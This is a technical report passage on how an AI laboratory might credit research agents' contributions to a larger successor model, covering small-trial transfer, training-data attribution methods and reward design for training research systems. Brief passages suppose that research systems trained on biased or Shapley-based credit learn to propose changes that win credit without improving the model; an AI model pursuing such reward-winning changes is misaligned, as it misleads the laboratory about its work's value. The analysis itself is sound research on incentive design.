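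Fitting a curve through results from several model sizes can, in principle, predict whether a gain will hold at full size. But in one study that tried eight ways of doing this, none gave better decisions than ranking the options at a single size with the same amount of computation.

They also tested whether the probability a small model gives to correct answers, the score that did well in the previous section, predicts which large model will solve more problems. It did so with about 80 per cent accuracy on two programming benchmarks, but was close to chance on two mathematics benchmarks. A contribution meant to improve mathematics could therefore earn consistent credit across small trials that is almost unrelated to how many problems the successor solves.

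Other studies suggest that small models predict the order of recipes better than the size of the differences between them. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an automated search for fine-tuning data on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The paper then reports how seven of the resulting recipes did on a 7-billion-parameter model. These were the top five at both sizes:

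| Recipe | Score at 1.5 billion | Score at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.23 | 51.90 |
| 1 | 41.96 | 51.92 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 49.22 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 51.76 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 50.33 |

Seven of the ten pairs of recipes kept their order on the large model. But recipe 3 was 5.9 points behind recipe 2 on the small model and only 0.1 behind on the large one. A laboratory that had credited recipe 2 with the small-model difference would have identified the better recipe but overestimated its advantage on the large model by 5.8 points.

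### Testing what AI agents find

The clearest failure to transfer comes from Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, which makes mistakes. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak model's accuracy)

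A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. It combines the weak labels with the strong model's preferences between two answers, and in the production data those preferences were too faint to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, since they asked the model only for a one-letter choice.

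This was one attempt with one method, which had scored 0.78 in the original task, not 0.97. The data and the training system also changed along with the model, so the result doesn't show that model size caused the failure. It does show that a high score on the original task doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. On the small models, the agents' best method had carried over to mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but not on programming. Conversely, methods that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, but the researchers think they might work on more capable ones.

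Later tests have been more encouraging. Karpathy's 20 changes had already carried over from 12 layers to 24, and *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a test across a larger increase in size. Sixteen GPT-6 Astra agents searched for better forms of linear attention, a way for a model to keep track of earlier text with less computation. They searched using models of 150 million parameters, and the best design still beat the baseline in every category of test at 1.3 billion parameters, with nearly 60 times as much computation. However, the team scaled up only the best design, so we don't know whether the runner-up would have beaten it at the larger size, or how much each of the earlier ideas behind the winning design contributed there.

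In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected ideas that agents had found in ten-minute training runs and gave them to a new search, which could combine and modify them. In a one-hour run, the resulting recipe reached a training loss of 2.544, against 2.617 for the reference recipe with the same computation. This is good evidence that short runs produce useful ideas, but weaker evidence about how much credit each idea deserves, because the second search could drop whatever no longer worked and the test used longer training rather than a larger model.

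Agents don't always notice that old findings need rechecking when they move to a larger model. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that moved from an image model of 5.8 million parameters to one of 22 million and kept the settings it had tuned. Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images, had lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points but raised the larger one's by 0.77. The agent rechecked its earlier decisions only after a person prompted it. The number of image categories also rose from 10 to 100, which may explain the reversal better than the model's size does.

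Short training runs can also mislead. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), rankings from five-minute runs had a correlation of only 0.54 with rankings from longer training of the same small models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 69 per cent of pairwise comparisons would come out the same way after longer training.

### What a few intermediate sizes add

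A credit based on a small trial reflects a change's value at one model size, with one amount of data, against one baseline. A change with a large measured gain will probably help the successor too, but how much it will help is far less certain. *DataDecide* reached 80 per cent accuracy when comparing whole datasets over a fiftyfold increase in computation, but a laboratory that goes straight from the billion-parameter trial to the successor is judging smaller changes over a more than millionfold increase.

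Tests at intermediate sizes shorten the jump to the full-size model, and they are most useful as a filter. In *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), agents find designs using 5 per cent of the training data, and those designs must then succeed on two sets of about 10 per cent before a full run. One set contains only new data and the other includes some of the old, so a design that only suits the text it was found on is likely to fail.

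Intermediate sizes are less useful for calculating an individual contribution's credit. The three trials in the first section's table use about 10²⁰, 10²² and 3 × 10²³ operations. Suppose a laboratory measures a gain with the same error σ at each size and fits a straight line to the gains against the logarithm of C. The predicted gain at 2 × 10²⁶ operations has an error of 1.9σ, or 3.8σ without the largest trial. With single runs and the seed noise assumed earlier, σ is 0.0018, so the prediction from all three sizes has an error of about 0.0035, even if the gains keep following a straight line up to the full size. That error is seven times as large as a contribution worth 0.0005. This extra noise may be why the fitted curves in *DataDecide* did no better than a ranking at one size.

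The same method works much better for all the contributions together. If 200 of them lower the loss by 0.1 in total, an error of 0.0035 is only 3.5 per cent of the gain. The laboratory can train the old recipe and the full new one at each of the three sizes, which takes six runs and about 440,000 chip-hours, to see whether the total gain grows or shrinks with model size. If it falls from 0.1 in the small trial to 0.06 in the large one, the small-scale credits are on average two thirds too high for the large model. Multiplying them all by 0.6 would correct the total, but it would still give too much credit to an optimizer whose advantage shrinks as models grow and too little to a change that only starts to work in large models.

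## Can training-data attribution credit a contributed dataset?

Small trials don't establish how much a contribution adds to a large model. For datasets, researchers can use training-data attribution, which estimates from the large model's own training run how the result would have changed with different data. The best methods predict the effect of removing a random 1 per cent of the training examples almost perfectly, at least in fine-tuning runs on models of up to 2 billion parameters. A contributed dataset is harder to credit because its examples resemble each other and may make up much more than 1 per cent of the data.

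### Estimating the effect of one example

The natural credit for a training example is its leave-one-out credit, but retraining the model once per example is infeasible. Researchers instead use the influence function, which Hampel introduced to statistics in 1974 and which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes as a classical substitute.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derive it in a few steps. Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over N examples. At that minimum, the slopes of the individual losses cancel out. If the laboratory lowers the weight of example k by ε, they no longer cancel, and the parameters move until they do. How far they move depends on the curvature H, a table of how much each slope changes when each parameter changes. The movement is about ε H⁻¹∇ℓₖ,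 where ∇ℓₖ is the gradient (the list of slopes) of the example's loss. Removing the example completely means setting ε to 1/N, so the test loss rises by about

(1/N) × ∇ℓ_test · H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ

From right to left, the three factors give the direction in which the example pulled the parameters, how far the parameters move when the example is removed, and how much that movement affects the test result.

For a model that is the average of 100 numbers, the curvature is 1 and the formula is easy to check. If the average is 5 and someone removes a 15, the formula estimates a change of (5 − 15) / 100 = −0.1. The true change is −10 / 99, or about −0.101.

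### What goes wrong in neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. A neural network's loss has many low points, and laboratories usually stop training before the model reaches one. The loss is also flat in some directions, so H has no inverse. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) points out that influence estimates are no longer guaranteed to be correct under these conditions.

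H also has 10¹⁸ entries for a billion-parameter trial model, so researchers have to approximate its inverse, which makes the estimate less accurate. They have used such approximations to study a language model with 52 billion parameters, which shows that the scores can be calculated at that scale but not that they are correct.

Influence functions also use only the finished model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that they therefore can't separate an example's effect in pre-training from its effect in fine-tuning. A laboratory needs that distinction to credit a post-training dataset.

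### Datamodels, TRAK and a way to keep score

Datamodels, from 2022, replace the formula with experiments. Researchers train thousands of models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts the result from which examples were present. Each example's coefficient is its credit. This applies the design described earlier, which tested 20 changes in the same 212 runs, to training examples. TRAK, from 2023, needs far fewer models. It treats the network as approximately linear and compresses each example's gradient with a random projection. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) notes that TRAK still needs several trained models to work well, and that the largest experiment in the original TRAK paper was fine-tuning BERT-base, a small language model from 2018.

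Researchers compare these methods using the linear datamodeling score. They draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and train a model on each. They then calculate the rank correlation between the measured losses on a test example and the losses the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

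A rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. If a method predicted every effect at a tenth of its true size, it would still score 1. This error doesn't matter to a researcher looking for the most harmful examples, but a laboratory that used the predictions to pay for a dataset in proportion to its effect would pay a tenth of the right amount.

### Shapley values from a single training run

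Researchers can also calculate a Shapley value for each training example by retraining on many subsets of the data. Wang and colleagues object to this for two reasons besides the compute it requires. First, randomness in training makes the values unstable. If one text lowers the loss by 0.000001 and seed noise is 0.0013, as in the nanoGPT speedrun, detecting the gain by comparing runs would take about 27 million runs with the text and as many without it. Second, the value is an average over models trained on different subsets with different seeds, so it would be the same for every model the recipe might produce, whereas a company usually wants to know what the data did for the model it is about to release.

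Their alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the credit separately at each training step. At a given step, the optimizer adds up the gradients of the examples in the batch and moves the parameters. The gain to divide is the resulting fall in validation loss. If the step is small, each example's part in the fall is about

η ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ_z

where η is the step size and z is the example. An example gets positive credit when its gradient points the same way as the validation gradient, meaning that training on it also improves the model on the validation text. To this approximation, the examples in a batch don't interact, so this quantity is already the Shapley value. An example's total credit is the sum over all the steps in which it appears.

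A more accurate version subtracts a term for interactions within the batch:

(η² / 2) ∇ℓ_z · H Σ ∇ℓⱼ

where H is now the curvature of the validation loss and the sum runs over the whole batch. This term lowers the credit of examples that resemble others. Suppose an example earns 10 by the first formula and each copy of it in the batch subtracts 0.5. One copy earns 9.5, while ten copies earn 5 each.

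Calculating these quantities directly would require a separate gradient for every example. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that, in each layer, an example's gradient is the product of two vectors that training computes anyway. They can therefore calculate the product of two gradients from two much smaller products. The simple version takes hardly longer than ordinary training, and the version with interactions takes about twice as long. Both are more than 30 times as fast as the direct calculation. On the final pre-training run in this report's example, the version with interactions would take roughly another 140 million chip-hours, about the same as ablating one dataset.

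### The credit depends on when the model sees the data

In-run credits for all the examples add up to the total fall in loss, so they satisfy the efficiency axiom. But they don't predict what would happen if one example were removed, because the calculation holds the rest of the run fixed.

Suppose a one-parameter model starts 8 away from its best value, and its loss is half the square of that distance. It trains on three identical examples in turn, and each halves the distance. The loss falls from 32 to 8, then to 2 and 0.5, so crediting each example with the drop at its step gives 24, 6 and 1.5. But leaving out any one of them would raise the final loss from 0.5 to 2, so leave-one-out credit is 1.5 for each. The Shapley value based on retraining is 10.5 for each. The in-run method uses Shapley values within a batch, but between batches it amounts to credit by order of merging.

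Wang and colleagues present this dependence on timing as an advantage because it shows how the value of data changes during training. When they measured credit for a passage of mathematics, general web pages helped at first, then briefly hurt, and finally made almost no difference. If a laboratory shuffles all its data together, the effects of timing should average out across large datasets. But timing would matter a lot if the laboratory saved one contributor's dataset for the last tenth of the run.

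### Tests on a small GPT-2

The experiments used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and the Pile, a public collection of text. In the first, the team took texts from the training data, asked GPT-4 to rewrite them, and calculated how highly each method ranked the original among about 320,000 training texts. For comparison, they included BM25, a standard search formula that matches words. These are average ranks over three originals:

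| Rewritten text | In-run, with interactions | Influence function | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic only | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917 |

Attribution thus finds connections that word matching misses. But three originals are too few to measure its accuracy, and nobody retrained the model to check whether they had that much influence. Word matching did better on a similar test, finding legal texts when the validation text was legal. It did 72.6 times as well as chance, while the in-run method did 16.9 times as well.

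The most useful experiment for crediting datasets involved retraining. Wang and colleagues scored the texts in a 10-billion-token sample of the Pile, found that about 16 per cent had negative credit, and trained a new model without them. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25 per cent fewer steps, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.33 if we leave aside the compute used to calculate the scores. The result shows that the sign of the credit is informative for a large group of texts, but doesn't test whether a text with twice the credit is worth twice as much. Filtering by influence functions helped almost as much, even though the team calculated them only for the model's last layers.

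The approximations were accurate within a single step of plain gradient descent. After the researchers discarded the most extreme cases, the typical error in the predicted change was under 5 or 10 per cent for the simple formula and under 2 or 4 per cent with interactions, depending on the step size. However, the researchers trained the model with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter, and calculated the credits as if training had used plain gradient descent. The credits therefore only approximately divide up the actual improvement. The laboratory must also choose the validation text before the run, or save many checkpoints and estimate the credits from those.

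### Differentiating through the whole run

To predict the effect of removing a training example, a method has to account for how the example affected the rest of training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this exactly for small changes in an example's weight. It gives each example a weight, normally 1, and treats the final test loss as a function of all the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is a metagradient, a gradient taken through the entire training run. To compute it, *MAGIC* fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, trains the model, and then works backwards from the last step to the first. At each step, it calculates how a small change in an example's weight would have altered the final loss, including through its effects on later steps.

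In the three-step example, this method gives each training example a credit of 1. The credits are now equal, as they should be for identical examples, but they are lower than the leave-one-out credit of 1.5 because the method estimates the effect of complete removal by extending a straight line from the effect of a small change.

The tests remove random groups of training examples. When the researchers dropped 1 per cent of the training images from a small image classifier, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the right size, whereas those of existing methods had to be rescaled to fit on the same chart. The researchers report similarly strong results for a 125-million-parameter GPT-2.

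The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which were built to predict the average result over many seeds, while this test measures how well they predict the result for one. Both language-model tests were fine-tuning runs, and the one on Gemma trained only a small set of added parameters, so neither shows that the method works for pre-training.

The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the laboratory must repeat it for every quantity it wants to explain. However, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one metagradient gives a prediction for every possible subset of the data. A laboratory interested in a single number, such as average validation loss, would need only one metagradient. At full size, computing it would take 420 to 700 million chip-hours, less than ablating six datasets separately.

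A more basic obstacle is that the method needs smooth training, in which a small change in a weight changes the result proportionally. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often isn't smooth, and that its metagradients are frequently infinite. They could fix this with changes such as moving a normalization step or widening the network, though this slightly reduced accuracy. Another remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and count only the later steps, but then the data in those first steps gets no credit. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that whether attribution is valid depends on the training recipe. The laboratory might therefore have to alter the successor model's recipe to measure credit, and recheck that attribution is valid whenever a contributor changes the optimizer.

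### One model or the average model?

MAGIC fixes the seed, which removes seed noise. This suits a company that wants to know why its released model behaves as it does, but it is less suitable for rewarding a contributor, because a dataset that helped with one seed might have done nothing with another. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the predictions over several seeds, but eight seeds would take as much compute as 24 to 40 training runs.

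Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead ask how an example changes the whole distribution of results over random seeds. They measure its influence in three ways: the change in the average result, the change in variance, and the distance between the distributions with and without the example. In a small curve-fitting task, removing the example that changed the distribution most barely moved the average but made the results much less predictable.

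They also tested predictions for a small network trained on data about the strength of concrete. Without retraining, they predicted how the distribution of results would change if part of the data were removed. The predicted distribution was closer than the original one to the distribution from models actually retrained without that data. All the demonstrations mentioned here used models far smaller than a language model, but the idea could matter for crediting data. In the Greek fine-tuning runs described earlier, one of three seeds produced a model that often failed to give its answer in the right form. A dataset that prevented such failures would be valuable even if it didn't improve the other two models.

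Reinforcement learning adds more randomness, because the model generates its own training text by attempting tasks. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested whether attribution could find the attempts that had taught it. Ranking training steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. On two of three seeds, it matched or beat the best method that targeted the behaviour. When Nautiyal controlled for the text's fluency, the results for individual attempts changed from seed to seed. A laboratory can't yet rely on these methods to decide which of a thousand contributed environments taught the model a skill.

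### From single examples to a dataset

The obvious way to credit a dataset is to add up the scores of its examples. For in-run credits with interactions, this sum equals the credit the dataset would get as a single contribution, because the formula includes only pairwise interactions. For methods that estimate the effect of removal, the sum can be badly wrong.

In the three-step case, removing any one training example raises the loss by 1.5, so the three scores add up to 4.5, but removing all three raises the loss by 31.5. The sum is smaller than the combined effect because the examples substitute for each other, as the step-size rule and the data filter partly did earlier. The sum is too large when examples depend on each other, as a set of problems and its solutions might.

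These errors grow with the size of the group because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of examples. A thousand examples have a thousand individual effects but almost half a million pairwise interactions. The same error appears in a simple average. If someone takes 100 numbers that average 5 and removes 20 that average 15, the individual estimates of the change add up to −2, but the true change is −2.5. In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, MAGIC's accuracy also falls as the share of removed examples rises from 1 to 20 per cent.

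Their tests are also easier than the problem a laboratory faces, because they remove examples at random. Removing a random 1 per cent takes a few examples from every topic and leaves plenty of similar ones. A contributed dataset may contain nearly all the examples of one skill, such as proofs in a particular formal language, so removing it leaves few similar examples to make up for the loss. A method that scores well on random subsets may therefore estimate the dataset's effect poorly. A laboratory could check by removing whole datasets from a smaller model's training data and comparing the results with the method's predictions.

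Crediting a dataset also requires an assumption about what the model would have been trained on instead. A dataset that fills 1 per cent of a 33-trillion-token run contains 330 billion tokens. Without it, the laboratory would probably have used another 330 billion tokens of ordinary text, but summed removal scores compare the dataset with no text at all. If the dataset's tokens improve the model 1.2 times as much as ordinary ones, only a sixth of the summed score reflects its advantage over ordinary text.

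Attribution can help with choosing training data even if these problems remain unsolved. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to select from about 270,000 fine-tuning examples for Gemma-2B. Training on the selected data gave scores of 36.7 per cent on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and 42.5 per cent on MMLU, compared with 35.2 and 41.2 per cent for training on all the examples. They repeatedly retrained the model and updated the selection, which corrects for interactions along the way. They also saw signs of overfitting, because they were choosing so many examples to suit a handful of test questions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by how well it guides such decisions, and warns that the examples that have influenced a model most so far may not be the best ones to train it on next. A dataset can therefore deserve a great deal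 of credit for past improvement even when adding more data like it would not help.

### Crediting a whole stage of training

Some contributions change a stage of training, such as a round of fine-tuning, rather than a set of examples. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) estimates how the finished model would have behaved if each stage had been left out. The estimates account for the learning-rate schedule, momentum (the part of each step carried over from earlier steps) and weight decay (a slight shrinking of the parameters at every step). The paper reports identifying stages responsible for both good and bad behaviour, and lists crediting development choices as a possible use.

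Crediting each training stage as a whole avoids adding up thousands of examples and accounts for the order of the stages. But a stage's effect depends on its settings, length and code as well as its data. If one agent supplied the fine-tuning data and another tuned the learning rate, the laboratory still has to divide the stage's credit between them.

### Settings and code

Metagradients also work for settings that can vary continuously. Engstrom and colleagues started with a constant learning rate for a small image classifier and followed the metagradient to adjust the whole schedule. After 50 adjustments, the schedule performed as well as the best of more than 1,000 they had tried in a grid search. Influence functions couldn't have done this because they handle only settings that appear in the loss being minimized, and the learning rate doesn't.

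But a metagradient measures the effect of slightly changing the current setting, not the improvement gained by choosing it. Suppose the loss is (z − 3)² plus a constant, and a contributor moves the setting z from 1 to 3. The loss falls by 4, yet the metagradient at 3 is zero, as it always is at the best value. Training once more with the old setting is a simpler way to measure the gain.

A code change usually has no gradient. Engstrom and colleagues handle discrete choices by replacing them with continuous ones, such as a weight between 0 and 1 for including or excluding an example. Researchers could similarly train a model that uses a mixture of two activation functions. The gradient would then show the effect of slightly changing the mixture, which may reveal little about replacing one function completely with the other. For a bug fix, there is no sensible mixture of the old code and the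 new, so the laboratory has to train again without the fix, or rely on small trials if it can't do that at full size.

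## Would rewards based on estimated credit be too weak to teach anything?

An error in one credit estimate matters little to a research system that learns from thousands of estimates. Reinforcement learning adds up small adjustments from many attempts, so errors in random directions largely cancel. The laboratory needs enough attempts for the useful part of the reward to outweigh the errors, and that number varies enormously between kinds of reward.

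### One reward for every contributor

The simplest choice is a team reward, in which every contributor's reward is the successor's total improvement. It requires no ablations, and an agent gains nothing by taking credit from another. But each agent's reward depends mostly on other agents' work.

Suppose a successor has N independent contributions, and the value of each varies with the same standard deviation t. The variance of the total is Nt², so each contribution explains 1/N of it. If an agent makes one contribution to each of K successors, the effects of everyone else's work average out to a standard error of

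t √((N − 1) / K)

This falls to t, the spread of a single contribution's value, when the number of successors, K, is about equal to the number of contributions, N. With 200 contributions, the laboratory would need about 200 successors. Anthropic finished three models between July and October 2026, and at that rate 200 would take 22 years.

Even if one AI system makes all 200 contributions, it learns about as much from one successor as it would from a single contribution with an exact score of its own. Each successor provides 200 attempts to learn from, but they all get the same reward. Adding up their adjustments makes the signal 200 times as large, but the noise grows just as much. Each adjustment has about √200 times as much noise as it would with an individual score, and adding 200 of them multiplies the noise by √200 again. A laboratory that trains nine successors a year would get the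 equivalent of nine exact scores.

### How noise slows learning

The simplest reinforcement-learning rule, called REINFORCE, makes an attempt more probable in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, usually the average reward:

adjustment = (R − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here R is the reward, b is the baseline and π(a) is the probability that the system gave to attempt a. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the attempt more probable. If R contains an error that averages zero whatever the system does, the term it adds to the adjustment also averages zero. The expected adjustment stays the same, but individual adjustments vary more widely around it.

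The amount of scatter depends on the reward's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects true differences in value. If the true gains have standard deviation t and the noise has standard deviation s,

reliability = t² / (t² + s²)

which is also the factor that corrects a measured gain for the winner's curse. Noise multiplies the variance of the adjustments by about 1/reliability, so the system needs about 1/reliability times as many episodes (an episode is one attempt with its reward) to learn equally well. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in older systems, where coarse credit was right on average but agents needed a great deal of experience to learn from it.

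The table assumes that true gains vary by 0.0005 in validation loss and that seed noise is 0.0013, as in the nanoGPT speedrun:

| Reward for one contribution | Reliability | Episodes needed, relative to an exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, 200 contributions | 0.005 | 207 |
| One small trial and one baseline run, unrelated seeds | 0.07 | 14 |
| Eight small trials and eight baseline runs | 0.37 | 2.7 |
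| One small trial and one baseline run, same seed (correlation 0.9) | 0.43 | 2.3 |

Testing each idea eight times cuts the number of episodes needed by a factor of about five but takes eight times as much computation per episode. If generating new ideas takes almost no resources, the laboratory should therefore test more ideas once each. When deciding whether to merge a particular change, it should instead test that change repeatedly, because a wrong decision about one change doesn't average out.

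These figures cover only errors that average out to zero. If small trials always overstate the value of a certain kind of optimizer, more episodes only make the system more likely to propose optimizers of that kind.

### Rewarding the difference each agent makes

Researchers at NASA worked on the dilution of team rewards in the 1990s. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed what people now call a difference reward:

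Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions with agent i's removed)

where G is the result for the whole group. This is leave-one-out credit used as a training reward. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's behaviour that raises its reward raises the group's result by exactly as much. Subtracting the second term also removes most of the variation that comes from the other agents.

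They tested it on a version of a puzzle about a crowded bar. Each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to attend, and a night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group. A night is worth the most with six visitors, so there are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold over the seven nights. Each agent learns only from the rewards it got on the nights it picked before.

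With the team reward, the agents took 1,250 weeks to find the best arrangement when only one night counted and 6,500 weeks when all seven did. With the difference reward, they were five times as fast in the first case and more than 30 times as fast in the second. The team reward worked well with few agents but became steadily less effective as their number grew, while adding agents hardly affected the difference reward.

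A third reward divided each night's value equally among the people who attended, so the rewards added up exactly to the group's total. It gave the worst results, and they declined over time. In a typical run with all nights counting, the group's weekly result after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal division.

One agent's choice shows why. In the best arrangement, six nights have six visitors each and the other 132 agents crowd into the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing. If one of them moves to a night with six visitors, that night's value falls from 2.207 to 2.180. Equal division gives the newcomer a seventh of 2.180, or 0.31, so it moves, whereas the difference reward for moving is 2.180 − 2.207 = −0.027, which keeps it where it is. A laboratory that split the credit for faster training equally among all the optimizer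 changes would similarly reward an agent for adding another change that the recipe didn't need.

Shapley values avoid this fault, but they lack the guarantee that makes the difference reward attractive. In the three-change example, suppose a new version of A gains 7 instead of 4 when added alone to the old recipe, but lowers the gain of the full recipe from 9 to 8.5. If nothing else changes, A's Shapley value rises from 4 to 4.83 even though the successor gets worse, while A's leave-one-out credit falls from 4 to 3.5. A system trained on Shapley values could therefore learn to make changes that suit recipes nobody will use.

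The difference reward took little computation in the bar problem because Wolpert and colleagues could use a formula to calculate what the group's result would have been without any given agent. A laboratory would need to run a full-size ablation for every contribution, and with the seed noise assumed above, the reliability would still be only 0.07.

### Counterfactual credit without retraining

For quick tasks, a second attempt can replace the formula. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains language models that work together, such as a "Thinker" that reasons about a problem and a solver that answers it. The solver also attempts the problem alone, and the Thinker's credit is the joint score minus the solver's score alone. Generating a second answer takes far less computation than training a second successor.

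Some methods avoid the second attempt by asking a model to estimate what would have happened. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that such estimates depend on the model that makes them and can't separate luck from a real contribution based on the outcome alone. They also depend on what replaces the removed step. For a research contribution, the replacement might be the old code or whatever another agent would have written that week, and the two can give very different credits.

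Meulemans, Schug and colleagues took another approach in 2023. Their method, described in *Would I have gotten that reward?* and called COCOA, learns from past episodes how often each action preceded each reward. An action's contribution to a reward is

w = P(the agent took this action, given that it later got the reward) / P(the agent takes this action) − 1

with both probabilities for the same starting situation. If an agent removes duplicate documents in half of its projects, and 80 per cent of the successful projects had duplicates removed, w is 0.8 / 0.5 − 1 = 0.6. If the share is 50 per cent among successful projects too, w is zero and the removal gets no credit. The learning direction is correct on average if these probabilities are exact, and in many problems it is less noisy than with REINFORCE.

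They also found a mistake in an earlier method, which measured each action's contribution to reaching a particular state instead of a particular reward. If every sequence of actions leads to a slightly different state, every action looks essential to the state the agent reached, and the method turns into REINFORCE. The same thing would happen if a laboratory asked which contributions were necessary to produce this exact successor, because all of them were, even the useless ones. The laboratory has to ask which contributions made an improvement of this size more likely.

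COCOA still learned slowly from noisy rewards that arrived immediately after an action. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) corrected this and cut the variance of the adjustments from 5.99 to 0.11 in a simple problem with two actions. But this test assumed perfect knowledge of the probability of each action given each reward. An agent with that knowledge already knows most of what the laboratory wants it to learn. Training on a longer problem, with the same perfect knowledge, ran for 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes of 50 steps. A laboratory that produces nine successors a year couldn't estimate these probabilities from its own history.

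### Why training rewards don't have to add up

The efficiency axiom requires credits to add up to the total. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that this requirement weakens incentives. Suppose ten partners share their firm's output equally, and the output is the sum of their efforts. A partner whose extra work adds one dollar keeps only ten cents of it, so every partner works too little.

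Each partner would work the right amount if he kept the whole dollar. But then all ten would have to gain a dollar whenever the output rose by one, and the firm's output can't cover that. Border's notes on the model, *Moral hazard in teams*, give the constraint as Σ sᵢ(x) = x, meaning that the payments must add up to the output x for every x. Holmström's solution is to bring in a principal, an outsider who runs a pay scheme in which the payments don't add up to the output. For example, the principal could charge each partner a fixed fee and pay each one the full value of the output.

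Training rewards are numbers, not money, so they don't have to add up to the total improvement. An AI laboratory can reward each of 200 agents with the full improvement, or use leave-one-out credits that add up to 10 when the gain is 9. Adding a constant to every reward also makes no difference, because REINFORCE subtracts the average reward. The efficiency axiom, which requires credits to add up to the total gain, is therefore no reason to prefer Shapley values for training.

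Free riding can still occur if the laboratory deducts costs from an agent's reward, such as the cost of its experiments. If the team reward is divided equally among 200 agents, an agent that runs an experiment would bear the full cost but receive only half a per cent of the benefit, so agents would learn to run too few experiments. Giving each agent the full team reward, or a difference reward, avoids this because the agent's reward then includes the whole benefit.

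### How strongly should pay depend on a noisy measure?

Economists also have a formula for how much incentives should weaken as measurement gets worse. Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the underlying result in 1987. A worker chooses an effort e, which he dislikes as much as losing ce²/2 in pay, so a larger c makes extra effort unpleasant more quickly. His measured output is e plus random noise with variance s². The employer pays him a fixed wage plus a share b of the measured output. He values uncertain pay at its average minus r/2 times its variance, where r is his risk aversion.

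He works until another unit of effort costs him as much as it pays, which gives e = b/c. The output minus the costs of effort and risk is then

b/c − b²/(2c) − r b² s² / 2

and it is highest when

b = 1 / (1 + r c s²)

If r and c are both 1, the worker should get half of his measured output when the noise variance is 1, and a fifth when it is 4. A linear scheme like this is optimal only under special assumptions, such as normally distributed noise and a particular form of risk aversion.

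The formula is a poor guide to how much weight a laboratory should put on noisy credits, because training a research system differs from paying a worker in several ways. A training procedure doesn't need compensation for risk, so r is zero and b = 1 however large the noise. There is usually no cost of effort either. The worker in the model already knows what effort does and only has to be persuaded to make it, while a research system still has to learn which actions work. Many training methods also rescale the rewards in each group, so halving them all would change nothing.

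Noise does call for smaller learning steps, for a different reason. If the true slope of the average reward is g, the noise in its estimate has variance v, and the reward curves downwards at a rate h, the expected improvement from a step of size η is

ηg² − (h η² / 2)(g² + v)

The best step is (1/h) × 1 / (1 + v/g²), which has the same form as the contract formula. But the laboratory can reduce v by averaging over more episodes, whereas the employer in the model cannot reduce the noise.

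Holmström's informativeness principle carries over better. As he explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), an additional signal improves a contract if and only if it reveals something about the worker's action that the existing signals don't. So such a signal is worth using even if it is very noisy. Pay should also depend on information that arrives late, and on other workers' results when they reveal something about shared luck.

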